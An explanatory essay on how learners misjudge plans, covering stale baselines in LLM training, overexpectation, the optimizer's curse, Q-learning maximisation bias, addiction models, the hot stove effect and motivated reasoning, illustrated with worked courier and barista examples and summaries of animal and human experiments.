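Large training systems often generate answers with an older copy of the model so that the hardware doesn't sit idle. The baseline, which is the group's average reward, then measures the older copy's performance. If that copy solved 30% of the problems and the current model solves 40%, the baseline is ten percentage points too low. If the model has become worse, the baseline is too high.

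Correcting with probability ratios creates its own difficulty, because a few answers can dominate the update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the ratio for answer $i$. If one of eight answers has a ratio of 8 and the others have 0.5, the effective sample size is about 2, so the program learns as noisily as it would from two ordinary answers.

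In a run with answers ten steps out of date, the effective sample size fell first. The gap between the old and current policies then shot up, and reward and validation accuracy dropped sharply. In another run, with an agent that used tools and a lag of only two steps, the size of the gradient spiked briefly just before the collapse. These signs are useful warnings because they appear while the reward still looks normal.

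Huang and colleagues shrink the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and change the baseline to

$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2 \lVert g_i\rVert^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2 \lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward and $g_i$ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Suppose the answer with the ratio of 8 is the only correct one and all the gradients are the same size. The plain average is 0.125, which gives that answer a weighted advantage of 8 × 0.875 = 7. The new baseline is about 0.97, and the weighted advantage falls to about 0.2.

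With both changes, the tool-using agent reached the same accuracy as training on fresh answers, but in about 42 hours instead of 105. This baseline minimises variance. Chung's three-armed example shows that this can be the wrong goal, so the good results may depend partly on the smaller learning rate.

### When the reward drops to zero

Sometimes the expectation is wrong because the policy has shifted to actions it can't learn from. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained a program to bid in a series of auctions against a rival that always bid 5. The program won with any higher bid but paid the full amount it bid, so the best bid was just above 5. It started with bids around 10 and learned to lower them. If an update lowered them slightly too far, the program lost every auction and earned exactly 0.

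REINFORCE without a baseline makes no update when every return is 0. A positive baseline produces updates by demoting the losing bids, but these updates don't lead back to winning. If the average bid is 4, demoting a bid of 4.2 lowers the average and demoting one of 3.8 raises it, so the two cancel. A baseline can help while the program still wins sometimes, because there are then winning bids to compare with losing ones.

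An actor-critic did no better. At one learning rate, all three runs improved substantially, then fell to almost no reward and stayed there. Near one of these collapses, the researchers compared the critic's values with simulated ones. In simulation, a losing bid was worth about 10, because later auctions could still bring reward, and a winning bid just above 5 was worth about 15. The critic's estimates were about 0 and −5. They were too low by about 10 and 20, which reversed the ranking of the two bids, and no constant correction to the baseline could have fixed that.

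Limiting the size of each update and using a smoother output function kept REINFORCE at a reward of around 20 in all three runs at each of the two larger settings. The actor-critic still collapsed in two of three runs at one of those settings and in all three at the other. Kumar and colleagues used very small networks and a single kind of auction, so it isn't clear how often this happens elsewhere.

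In the log, the average reward climbs, then drops to near zero and stays there, while the share of episodes with a nonzero return falls toward zero. The gradient also vanishes if there is no baseline, but it may not if there is a critic, so a nonzero gradient doesn't prove that the program is still learning anything useful.

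## When good results fall short of inflated expectations

The bidding program's rewards fell, but a learner can also demote a plan whose rewards haven't changed, if the learner has come to expect more than the plan can produce. This can happen even when every estimate behind that expectation was reasonable.

### Two predictions for one reward

*Learning to predict*, a chapter of *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the example of a barista who always gets a $1 tip from each of two customers, A and B. One day they come in together. The barista expects $2, but they leave $1 between them. The Rescorla–Wagner update uses the same error, −1, to adjust the prediction for each customer. The table shows what happens over three joint visits with a learning rate of 0.2.

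| Joint visit | Expected from each | Expected in total | Tip | Error | New expectation for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 1 | −0.36 | 0.61 |

After many joint visits, each expectation settles at $0.50. If A then comes in alone, the barista expects $0.50, even though A has never left less than $1 when alone. Psychologists call this effect overexpectation.

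The mistake comes from adding the two predictions together. No pair of numbers can give the right prediction of $1 for A alone, B alone and both together. If the three kinds of visit are equally common, the expectation for each customer stays near $0.67, and the prediction is wrong on every visit. A learner with a third weight for "both together" could set it to −1 and leave the other two at 1.

Animals show the same loss. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, describes an experiment by Lattal and Nakajima in which rats learned that a light and two sounds each signalled a food pellet. The experimenters then played one sound together with the light and gave the usual single pellet. Afterwards, the rats checked the food tray much less often when they heard that sound than when they heard the other one, even though food had followed it every time. Blaisdell, Denniston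 and Miller (2001) list five earlier studies with this kind of result and one without it.

Rescorla also tested whether the same reward could weaken one signal and strengthen another. Pigeons learned that two lights each brought grain immediately, but that neither did when a noise was on. Then the grain began to arrive after a delay, which made it a weaker reward. One light now appeared alone and the other with the noise. If immediate grain is worth 1, delayed grain 0.6 and the noise −1, the light on its own predicts 1 and produces an error of −0.4, while the light with the noise predicts 0 and produces an error of +0.6. The pigeons pecked less at the first light and more at the second, as these errors predict. (Rescorla adds that in some experiments from 2000, two signals presented together did not change by the same amount, which the rule says they should.)

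An animal may not lose the original learning for good. *Learning to predict* reports that Blaisdell and colleagues restored the response to one signal by repeatedly presenting its partner without reward. This makes sense because if the partner predicts no reward, the other signal must predict all of it. The Rescorla–Wagner update can't produce this recovery, since it never changes the weight of an absent signal. *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* reports that crickets recovered from overexpectation with time alone.

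The brain also seems to distinguish a reward that is smaller than expected from one that is missing, although both produce a negative error. *Different methods of fear reduction are supported by distinct cortical substrates* describes rats that learned to fear a tone and a flash. The rats needed the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, to become less afraid through overexpectation, but not to become less afraid when the shocks stopped.

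Whether a reward falls short can also depend on whether the animal counts rewards per trial or per unit of time. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, trained one group of mice with signals that lasted 20 seconds on average and always brought a pellet. A second group had signals that lasted 10 seconds on average and brought a pellet on half of the trials. Both groups then received two of their signals together for 20 seconds, always with one pellet. If the mice count per trial, the first group should expect two pellets and the second only one, so only the first should be disappointed. If they count per unit of time, both groups should expect two pellets and be disappointed, because each signal had brought an average of one pellet per 20 seconds.

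Responding fell by about the same amount in both groups, which supports counting by time. Just after a signal ended, however, the mice's responses depended on the probability per trial, so they had learned both quantities. Similarly, a courier who counts fees per trip and one who counts fees per hour could disagree about whether the same day was disappointing.

### Why the chosen plan disappoints

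A learner can also expect too much because it picks the plan with the highest estimate. Suppose the courier tries ten new roads a few times each. All ten average 20, but the courier's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The courier then picks the road with the highest estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the courier expects about 27.7. The road still averages 20, and the courier demotes it for falling 7.7 short.

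Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The average disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options to about 2.04 with thirty. It shrinks when one option is clearly better, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported, because an error in the simulation had understated it (Smith and Winkler, 2007). If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, a decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not the 0.22 first reported. With true values three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

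The courier could easily mistake this disappointment for a sign that the road has got worse, and start learning faster or looking for a cause. Trying the other roads again would help show which explanation is right. If fees had dropped across town, every road would tend to fall short of its estimate. If selection caused the disappointment, then on average the chosen road falls short by 7.7 and the other nine beat their estimates by about 0.9 each.

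Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates before choosing, using Bayesian statistics. Each estimate moves toward what is typical for such options, and noisier estimates move further. If the true averages of roads vary around 20 with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and an estimate $x$ has an error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the adjusted estimate is

$$20 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - 20)$$

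Let $\tau$ be 5. A road estimated at 30 from a couple of trips, with an error of 10, drops to 22. A road estimated at 27 from many trips, with an error of 2, drops only to 26, so the courier should take the second road. When all the errors are the same size, the adjustment removes the disappointment but doesn't change which road ranks first.

The adjustment works only if the courier has a fair idea of the typical reward from a road and how much rewards vary between roads. A hierarchical analysis estimates both from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes a paper its author published using the same approach a year after Smith and Winkler's.

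### Maximisation bias in Q-learning

Q-learning, an algorithm that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, picks the highest estimate at every step. It stores a score $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and updates it with

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Bigr]$$

The maximum is the highest score of any action in the next situation. If the scores contain random errors, this maximum is too high on average, which is called maximisation bias. The update then carries the excess into the previous action's score.

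Suppose all ten roads start on the far side of a bridge, and the courier could instead take a job on the near side that always pays 24. With no discounting, Q-learning values crossing the bridge at about 27.7, so the courier crosses and earns 20. The trip lowers the score of the road taken, but another overrated road may then have the highest score. The courier can be disappointed several times before crossing looks worse than staying.

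More experience helps if the learning rate falls over time. With a fixed rate, the latest few rewards always affect the score, so the errors never disappear. If each fee varies with a standard deviation of 25 and the learning rate is 0.1, every road's score keeps a typical error of about 5.7, even if the courier keeps trying all the roads.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, reduces the bias with two tables of scores learned from different trips. One table picks the next action and the other supplies its value:

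$$Q_A(s,a) \leftarrow Q_A(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[r + \gamma\, Q_B\bigl(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\bigr) - Q_A(s,a)\Bigr]$$

A road that table A overrates by chance is no more likely than any other to be overrated in table B, so B's estimate of it is right on average. The program updates A on some trips and B on others, and the tables swap roles when it updates B.

However, double estimation tends to produce values that are too low when the options differ, because the first table sometimes picks the wrong option. The comparison below shows the methods in two cases. A single table has errors of 5, while each of the two tables in double estimation has errors of about 7.1 because it learns from only half the trips.

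| Roads across the bridge | Best true average | Single estimate | Double estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten roads averaging 20 | 20 | 27.7 | 20 |
| One averaging 25 and one averaging 20 | 25 | 26.0 | 23.5 |

In the second case, double estimation makes the larger error, so the courier takes the job that pays 24 even though crossing the bridge is worth 25. The method also needs the two sets of errors to be independent. Programs that use neural networks often use an older copy of the same network in place of the second table. If both copies overestimate the value of the same road, most of the bias remains.

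### Rewards compared with their neighbours

People often judge a reward by comparing it with the other rewards in the same setting. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned about pairs of options. Some pairs could win money and others could lose it. Getting nothing is disappointing in a pair where wins are common, but a relief in one where losses are common. When the researchers later mixed the pairs, people tended to prefer an option that had usually avoided a loss to one that had occasionally won, even though the first lost money on average and the second made money. This preference was clearest when they had seen the results of both options during learning.

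In 2021, Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Palminteri tested the effect with different amounts of reward. Both options in one pair could give 10 points, and both in another could give 1 point. In each pair, the better option gave points 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The last column shows what each option would score if the learner divided each reward by the largest one available in its pair.

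| Option | Average reward | Score within its pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points, 75% of the time | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 points, 25% of the time | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 point, 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 point, 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When people later had to choose between the second and third options, they tended to take the third, which lost them an average of 1.75 points each time. The second option had yielded more than three times as many points, but it had always been the worse option in its pair. Making the original task easier to learn made this mistake more common, probably because people adapted more fully to each pair.

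Relative scoring helps within a pair because it makes a difference of half a point as easy to learn as a difference of five. Group baselines for language models deliberately use the same comparison. An answer with a reward of 0.5 gets an advantage of −0.3 in a group averaging 0.8 and +0.3 in a group averaging 0.2. This is harmless as long as answers are compared only with other answers to the same question. The people in Bavard's experiment made mistakes when they had to choose between options from different pairs.

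Language models can make the same error when they learn from examples in a prompt. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) gave several models choices between paired options and found signs that they scored each option relative to its partner. Spelling out the comparisons in the prompt improved choices within the original pairs but worsened choices within new ones. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) included a complete record of past rewards in every prompt, which was enough to compare the options correctly, but GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 still favoured options that had beaten their partners.

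The bias disappeared when the models were prompted to estimate the expected rewards. Much stronger models have since replaced both, and many now work through a problem before they answer, so they may be less prone to the bias, at least when they estimate the expected rewards.

### After a reward shrinks

Learners sometimes compare a reward with what they used to get. In 1942, Leo Crespi trained rats to run along an alley for a large amount of food, then switched them to a small amount. They soon ran more slowly than rats that had always received the small amount. Charles Flaherty later studied this effect, called successive negative contrast, with sugar water. Rats switched from a 32% solution to a 4% one drank less than rats that had always had 4%, and usually recovered within days.

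The Rescorla–Wagner update doesn't explain the dip. Suppose a road has always paid 50 and now pays 20. With a learning rate of 0.2, the courier's expectation falls to 44, then 39.2, and approaches 20 from above. A courier who has only ever earned 20 there expects 20, so the first courier should still be keener. But Crespi's rats were less keen after their reward was cut than rats that had always received the smaller reward.

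A simple way to produce the dip is to let disappointment reduce how good the reward seems. If the courier values each fee at 20 plus half the prediction error, the first reduced fee is worth 20 − 15 = 5. The next two are worth 8 and 10.4, and the value returns to 20 as the expectation falls. This matches the temporary drop, but it isn't the only explanation, because a rat that stops to search for the missing food will also run more slowly and drink less.

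If the courier chooses a road by how good the latest fee seemed, the disappointment would make a second road that has always paid 15 look better for several trips, even though the first still pays 5 more.

### Blocking

A correct expectation can cause the opposite problem, because it leaves no error to learn from. Suppose customer A, who tips $1, starts coming in with a friend, C, and the tip is still $1. The barista expects $1 from A and nothing from C, so the error is 0 and C's score stays at 0. If C is now paying the whole tip and A moves away, the barista will expect nothing from a customer who leaves $1 every time. If A and C had always come in together, each would have a score of 0.50.

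Kamin found this effect, known as blocking, in rats. It became a standard test for theories of learning, but it has turned out to be less dependable than expected. *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports 15 experiments with rodents that failed to produce it, even though their procedures closely matched published ones and were sometimes identical. Maes and colleagues suspect that publication bias, journals' tendency to publish successful experiments, made blocking look more reliable than it is.

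The psychologist Fabian Soto replied that current theories don't predict blocking when the two signals are of the same type, such as two sounds, because animals partly treat them as one signal. This applied to 10 of the 15 experiments, so it doesn't explain the other five. In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes and colleagues called for experiments to establish when blocking occurs, instead of relying on theory to explain the failures afterwards. In mice, at least, blocking depends on the type of the first signal and how long they have trained with it.

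Expectations may still affect learning despite these failures. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes recordings in which dopamine cells did not react when no reward followed a blocked signal, but fired when an unexpected reward did. The animals had apparently not learned to expect a reward after that signal. The safest conclusion is that blocking is real but happens under narrower conditions than textbooks used to imply.

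A low score for a blocked signal can also be hard to interpret. *Uncertainty and blocking in human causal learning* (Jones, Mitchell and Zaksaite, 2022) contrasts two explanations of blocking. One is that the first signal prevents people from linking the second to the outcome. The other is that people reason that the joint trials reveal nothing about the second signal, because the outcome would have happened anyway. The barista, for example, has no evidence that C is a poor tipper. A learner that stores only a score of 0 can't tell whether a signal has no value or its value is unknown, so it may reject a plan that it should have tested.

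### Expectations that never catch up

With an ordinary reward, the expectation rises until it matches the reward, and then learning stops. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that addictive drugs prevent this. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so if dopamine signals a positive prediction error, the brain gets that signal however much it already expected. For a single action followed by the drug, with no discounting and no later rewards, the model's error is

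$$\delta = \max(R - V + D,\ D)$$

where $R$ is the drug's ordinary reward, $V$ is the expectation and $D$ is the extra dopamine signal. The error can never fall below $D$.

The expectation keeps growing only because of the lower limit. Without it, the error would be $R + D - V$, so the drug would act like a slightly larger reward and $V$ would settle at $R + D$. Redish's simulations used 1 for $R$ and 0.025 for $D$, which would make $V$ level off at 1.025. With the limit and a learning rate of 0.1, $V$ passes 1 after about 36 doses and then rises by 0.0025 with every dose, reaching about 3.4 after 1,000.

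A drug in this model can never fall short of expectations, so the plan to take it is never demoted. The simulated user still responds to prices and alternatives, but less and less as it gains experience. In one simulation, raising the cost reduced drug use about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. Redish thought it very unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit, and showed that similar behaviour appears if dopamine becomes less effective with each dose.

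The model predicts that drugs will not show blocking, because they always produce an error to learn from. Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in rats in 2007 and found blocking. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, also describes a test by Marks and colleagues. Rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Redish's model predicts that the remaining lever will gain value, because even a small dose produces a positive error. An ordinary expectation rule predicts that it will lose value, because the dose is smaller than expected. The results did not fit Redish's model.

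Redish suggests that the model may apply only to the minority of animals that lose control of their drug use, and cites a nicotine experiment as support. *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014) reports how much rats in that experiment pressed a lever to bring up a second signal. A score of 0.5 means the rats pressed that lever no more than one that did nothing.

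| Reward | Second signal after a reliable first signal | Second signal without one |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The food results show blocking. The nicotine results are much harder to interpret, because neither group reliably learned about the second signal, and blocking can only be detected if the rats without a reliable first signal learn about the second. The support for Redish comes from seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine signal and averaged 0.74 for the second. But the same lever was active in both tests, so a rat that liked that lever would have scored well in both. The strongest responders to food didn't show this pattern, which counts against that explanation, but there were only eight of them.

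Jaffe and colleagues also argue that cocaine was a poor test of the idea. Cocaine keeps released dopamine in place and can reduce the firing of dopamine cells, whereas nicotine increases the brief bursts that are supposed to signal errors. This weakens the case against the general mechanism, but Redish built the original model around cocaine.

Experiments that stimulate dopamine cells directly give the model mixed support. Besides undoing blocking, stimulation can prevent extinction, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, and the model would predict both. But in three experiments described in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, signals that came before the stimulation did not gain value. The rats instead learned which event would follow. If dopamine mainly helps animals learn such connections,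 an extra burst won't necessarily inflate a drug's value.

*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revised Redish's model to allow for blocking. In this version, long-term drug use raises the level of reward that the brain treats as normal, which also makes the user more impulsive about other rewards. An ordinary pleasure could then fall short of that level even if it was as rewarding as before.

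## When a demoted plan is never tried again

A learner that wrongly demotes a good plan has to try the plan again to discover the mistake. But the demotion makes another try less likely, and a learner that always picks the plan with the highest score may never try it again.

Suppose the courier scores the shortcut at 25, its true average, and the main road at 20. The courier always takes the road with the higher score, then moves that score halfway toward the fee from that trip. If the first shortcut trip pays nothing, the shortcut's score falls to 12.5 and the courier switches to the main road. The main road always pays 20, so its score stays at 20 and the courier never tries the shortcut again, earning 5 less per trip on average from then on.

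An error in the other direction tends to correct itself. If the first trip pays 50, the shortcut's score rises to 37.5, which is just as far from the true average as 12.5. But the courier now takes the shortcut again, and the next fee brings the score down to 31.25 on average.

A lucky start only delays the switch. The score never reaches 50, so two empty trips in a row always bring it below 12.5, and that eventually happens. The courier takes the shortcut 2.7 times on average before giving it up, and the chance of still using it after ten trips is less than 3%.

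Averaging all the results works better. Suppose the courier counts the initial 25 as one earlier trip and averages it with every fee since. An empty first trip still lowers the score to 12.5, but later fees move it less and less, so a courier who starts well may stay on the shortcut forever. The chance of ever giving it up falls from 100% to about 75%, or to about 35% if the initial 25 counts as ten earlier trips. But a courier who counts it as ten trips reacts more slowly when the road really is bad, and makes three wasted trips instead of one if the shortcut closes for good on the first day.

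### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and never again sat on any stove lid, even a cold one.

The effect can occur without any dislike of risk, provided the learner sees only the results of the plans it chooses and favours plans that have done well. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* explains that a risky option produces very poor results more often than a safe one with the same average, and that one such result may end the trials. The courier can therefore look as cautious without a surprise penalty as it would with one. Denrell and March argue that the effect also works against new options.

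The strength of this effect depends on the learner. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* simulated learners that use the Rescorla–Wagner update. The learners became trapped in the safe option when their learning rate was high, when they nearly always chose the option with the highest score, or both.

The bias can appear even if the learner doesn't drop a plan completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The option's true average is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time.

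This happens because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two results average +1, ten more results with an expected value of 0 bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more such result raises the expected average only to −2/3.

Denrell proves that even learners that use Bayes' rule correctly, though right on average, still mostly end up with estimates that are too low. In one simulation, 58% of them did. The average comes out right because the low estimates have less evidence behind them and so are less extreme than the high ones.

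These biases fade as long as the learner keeps collecting results. But the courier who always takes the higher-scored road gets no new results from the other road, so the error in that road's score is never corrected.

### Experiments on people

People follow the highest score less strictly, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students choose 400 times between a sure 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points. The risky option was slightly better, worth 3.2 points on average.

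The hot stove effect should drive people away from the risky button. But people also tend to rely on a few recent results, which often include no zeros and so make the risky button look better than it is. In an earlier experiment with the same options, participants chose the risky button 63% of the time, which suggested that the hot stove effect was weak. Fujikawa's students chose it 48% of the time, and Fujikawa concluded that the two tendencies were about equally important.

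Three of the students pressed the risky button only once in 400 trials, which the theory predicts if that press paid nothing. But two others never pressed it, so a bad result can't explain their choices. The comparison is also between different groups of people in different laboratories.

Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, found evidence against the hot stove effect. Participants chose among options whose payoffs changed over time, and the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk.

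Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, tested whether a false belief survives when people are free to correct it. Participants drew balls from two bags with the same 3:1 mix of two colours. In the first 16 draws, the computer showed 12 balls from one bag and 4 from the other, which led people to think the bags differed. They then made 84 draws from whichever bag they liked.

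In one experiment, drawing a ball could win points, and in the other it could lose them. The false belief that the bags differed clearly survived only among people who were trying to avoid losses and whose draws were mostly harmless. At the end, they still thought the chance of drawing the common colour differed between the bags by 7 percentage points, compared with 1 percentage point when most draws lost points. People whose bag rarely causes a loss have little reason to try the other one.

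When people were trying to win and usually did, the final figure was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Since 4 isn't far from 7, the difference between seeking gains and avoiding losses is tentative.

*Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of the research, cites a study from outside the laboratory in which company managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less. This fits the hot stove effect, but the managers may also have learned something true about debt.

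### Plans that used to be bad

A demotion can also be correct at first and become wrong later. During the long roadworks, the courier is right to expect nothing from the shortcut. When the roadworks end, the shortcut averages 25 again, but its score stays near 0 because the courier no longer takes it. More accurate learning beforehand wouldn't have prevented this error.

*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022) tested how well people cope with such changes. Participants chose 100 times between a sure 250 points and a risky option that paid 500 or nothing. For some, the chance of 500 rose steadily from 1% to 100%, so the risky option became the better one halfway through. For others, it fell from 100% in the same way. Some participants saw only the result of their choice, and others saw the results of both options. The table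 shows how often they chose the better option in the second half.

| Results shown | Risky option improving | Risky option getting worse |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen option only | 44% | 67% |
| Both options | 52% | 64% |

People were slower to return to an option that had improved than to leave one that had got worse. Showing them the results of both options cut the difference from 23 percentage points to 12, so missing information seems to explain about half of it. The rest must have another cause, such as sticking with an early impression.

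People who gave more weight to recent results adapted better to changes in either direction. But giving recent results a lot of weight also makes the courier drop the shortcut after a single empty trip.

### What it costs to try again

The obvious remedy is to retry demoted plans occasionally, but each retry loses reward if the demotion was right. The table compares several retry rules for a courier who has scored the shortcut at 0. While the shortcut stays closed, the courier gives up the main road's reward of 20 on each retry. Once the shortcut reopens, half of the retries earn 50.

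| When the courier retries | Cost per trip while closed | Average wait for a paying trip after reopening |
|---|---|---|
| At random, on 5% of trips | 1.0 | 40 trips |
| At random, on 2% of trips | 0.4 | 100 trips |
| On every 50th trip | 0.4 | about 75 trips |
| When the score, raised by 0.1 for each trip away, passes 20 | 0.1 | about 300 trips |

With the same number of retries, an agent that retries on a schedule finds the reopened road sooner on average than one that retries at random, because random retries sometimes leave long gaps. But a scheduled agent can miss the reopening if its schedule matches a pattern in the world, such as a market that blocks the road on every day the agent tries it.

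The last rule is a form of optimism, since it allows for the chance that a road may have improved since the courier last used it. It also retries near misses more often. A road scored at 12.5 gets another try after about 75 trips, and one scored at 0 after about 200. Starting with a high score helps much less. If the shortcut starts at 100, the courier keeps using it after two empty trips at the beginning, but once the score has come down, two in a row will still end its use.

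The courier may give up the shortcut again even after learning that it can pay. If the courier moves the score halfway toward each fee, one payment of 50 always lifts it to at least 25. The courier then returns to the shortcut at once, but gives up again after one or two more empty trips. With random retries on 5% of trips, this courier uses the open shortcut on only about 12% of trips and earns 20.6 on average.

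A courier who averages all past fees and retries at the same rate will eventually use the shortcut on 95% of trips and earn an average of 24.75 per trip. But if the record includes 100 empty trips from the roadworks, the shortcut's average won't reach 20 until the courier has taken the reopened road about 400 more times, which takes about 8,000 trips at a 5% retry rate. Retries therefore work well only if the learner can tell bad luck from a lasting change. Retrying less often over time saves money and can preserve the guarantee that Chung and colleagues proved, but later changes then take longer to notice.

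A test also needs several retries, because a single retry on an open road fails half the time, while five in a row all fail only 3% of the time. If the road is still closed, the courier loses 100 over those five trips. If the courier thinks there is a 10% chance that the road has reopened, the test has an expected loss of 90 and an expected gain of about 0.5 for each remaining trip. It is then worth doing only if the courier will make more than about 180 more trips.

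The same problem arises when an AI program tests changes to its own software. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) describes a program that does this for video analysis and drops a line of improvement if the first trial doesn't beat the current version. The chance of losing a good idea is

$$P_{\text{lost}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\omega-\Delta}{\sigma}\right)(1-\rho)$$

$\Delta$ is the idea's true advantage, $\omega$ is how far a first trial falls short of that advantage on average, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and $\rho$ is the chance that the program reconsiders a rejected idea. With the paper's figures of $\Delta = 0.65$, $\omega = 1.01$ and $\sigma = 1.65$ percentage points, and $\rho = 0.076$, the chance of losing the idea is about 54%. Raising $\rho$ to 0.5 would cut it to about 29%. Both results assume that every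 reconsidered idea is saved, so the real losses would probably be higher.

Slower learning is another protection. Denrell and March found that learners try more risky and new options when they adapt slowly, act imprecisely or recall past results less reliably. But such learners also stay longer with bad plans that won't improve.

The easiest remedy is to learn the results of plans without carrying them out. The courier could ask a colleague who still uses the shortcut. *Hot Stove Effect* similarly notes that friends and bosses expose people to activities they would otherwise avoid. This doesn't work if every courier gave up the shortcut during the same roadworks. People also make limited use of such information. When Konstantinidis and colleagues kept the chance of 500 points at 50% throughout, showing people the results of both options raised the share of risky choices only from 38% to 44%.

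### When the plan is to look

A demotion is especially hard to correct when the demoted act is looking for information. Suppose a courier can check a notice at the depot to see whether the shortcut is blocked that day. Reading it earns the courier 50 on clear days and 20 by the main road on the others, for an average of 35, compared with 25 for taking the shortcut without reading it.

Each blocked day is 15 worse than the courier expects and each clear day is 15 better, so the errors cancel and a courier that makes small updates keeps reading. But if the courier moves the score halfway each time, two blocked days in a row lower the score for reading from 35 to 23.75, which is below 25. The courier then stops reading, even though the notice was useful on both days.

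In Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a broader argument, which he credits to a dialogue between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo. If lions maul you in lion country, your brain should demote the plan of going there. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant. If your visual system learned from unpleasant outcomes in the same way, it would learn not to recognise lions, and a lion would eat you. Alexander concludes that reward trains the brain regions that choose actions, but mostly not those that work out what is true.

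Some acts, such as turning your head to check a yellowish blob, fall between the two because their purpose is to find out what is there. Most people would turn their heads, yet people who suspect that they are behind on their taxes often avoid checking, and their finances get worse. Alexander speculates that the brain handles something as new as taxes partly in regions that learn from reward. If those regions handled it entirely, people could train themselves to believe that they had paid, but even a small role for them might be enough for people to learn not to check.

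He explains motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what is comfortable, in the same way. Judging whether a favourite policy worked involves choosing which sources to read, how much attention to give them and whether to make excuses. If reward affects those choices, unwelcome evidence will gradually get less attention.

### Objections and replies

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* includes several objections to Alexander's account. A commenter called Fox argued that he had misdescribed reinforcement learning. According to Fox, a learner should compare actions given the current situation, and if there is a lion, running away is better than not running. If the learner is unsure of the situation, it should use its best estimate of the probabilities. Recognising lions then leads to more reward, so reward could train the visual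 system to do it. Fox suspected that people leave tax letters unopened because they dislike opening them more than they value the contents.

Alexander agreed that this would hold for a perfect reasoner, but doubted that the brain is one. While on a diet, he had walked through a friend's kitchen and glanced at the edge of the counter for brownies, but avoided looking at the part where they were most likely to be. This is a weak counterexample, because someone on a diet has a good reason not to look at brownies. Fox's point also applies to the depot notice. With accurate averages, the courier keeps reading unless a blocked notice feels as bad as losing more than 20, in which case reading really would be worth less than 25 to that courier.

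Other commenters argued that the later harm should outweigh the unpleasantness of looking, since being eaten is much worse than seeing a lion. Alexander replied with the case of someone who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and misreading the colour brings no later penalty. Yet the person doesn't start seeing red arrows as green.

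That is a good reply to the claim that later harm keeps each individual perception accurate. But as Alexander concedes, reward could still have shaped vision as a whole, because a change that turned red arrows green would damage sight in other ways. The reply also doesn't explain why someone stops an ordinary action like opening the app.

A third objection was that noticing threats may have its own reward signal. According to one commenter, part of the visual system receives a burst of dopamine when something frightening or exciting happens, so spotting a lion rewards that region. Opening an email depends on other regions, which respond to whether life is going well. This objection changes Alexander's account more than it refutes it. Both kinds of region would learn from rewards, though different ones, and people would still learn to avoid the email.

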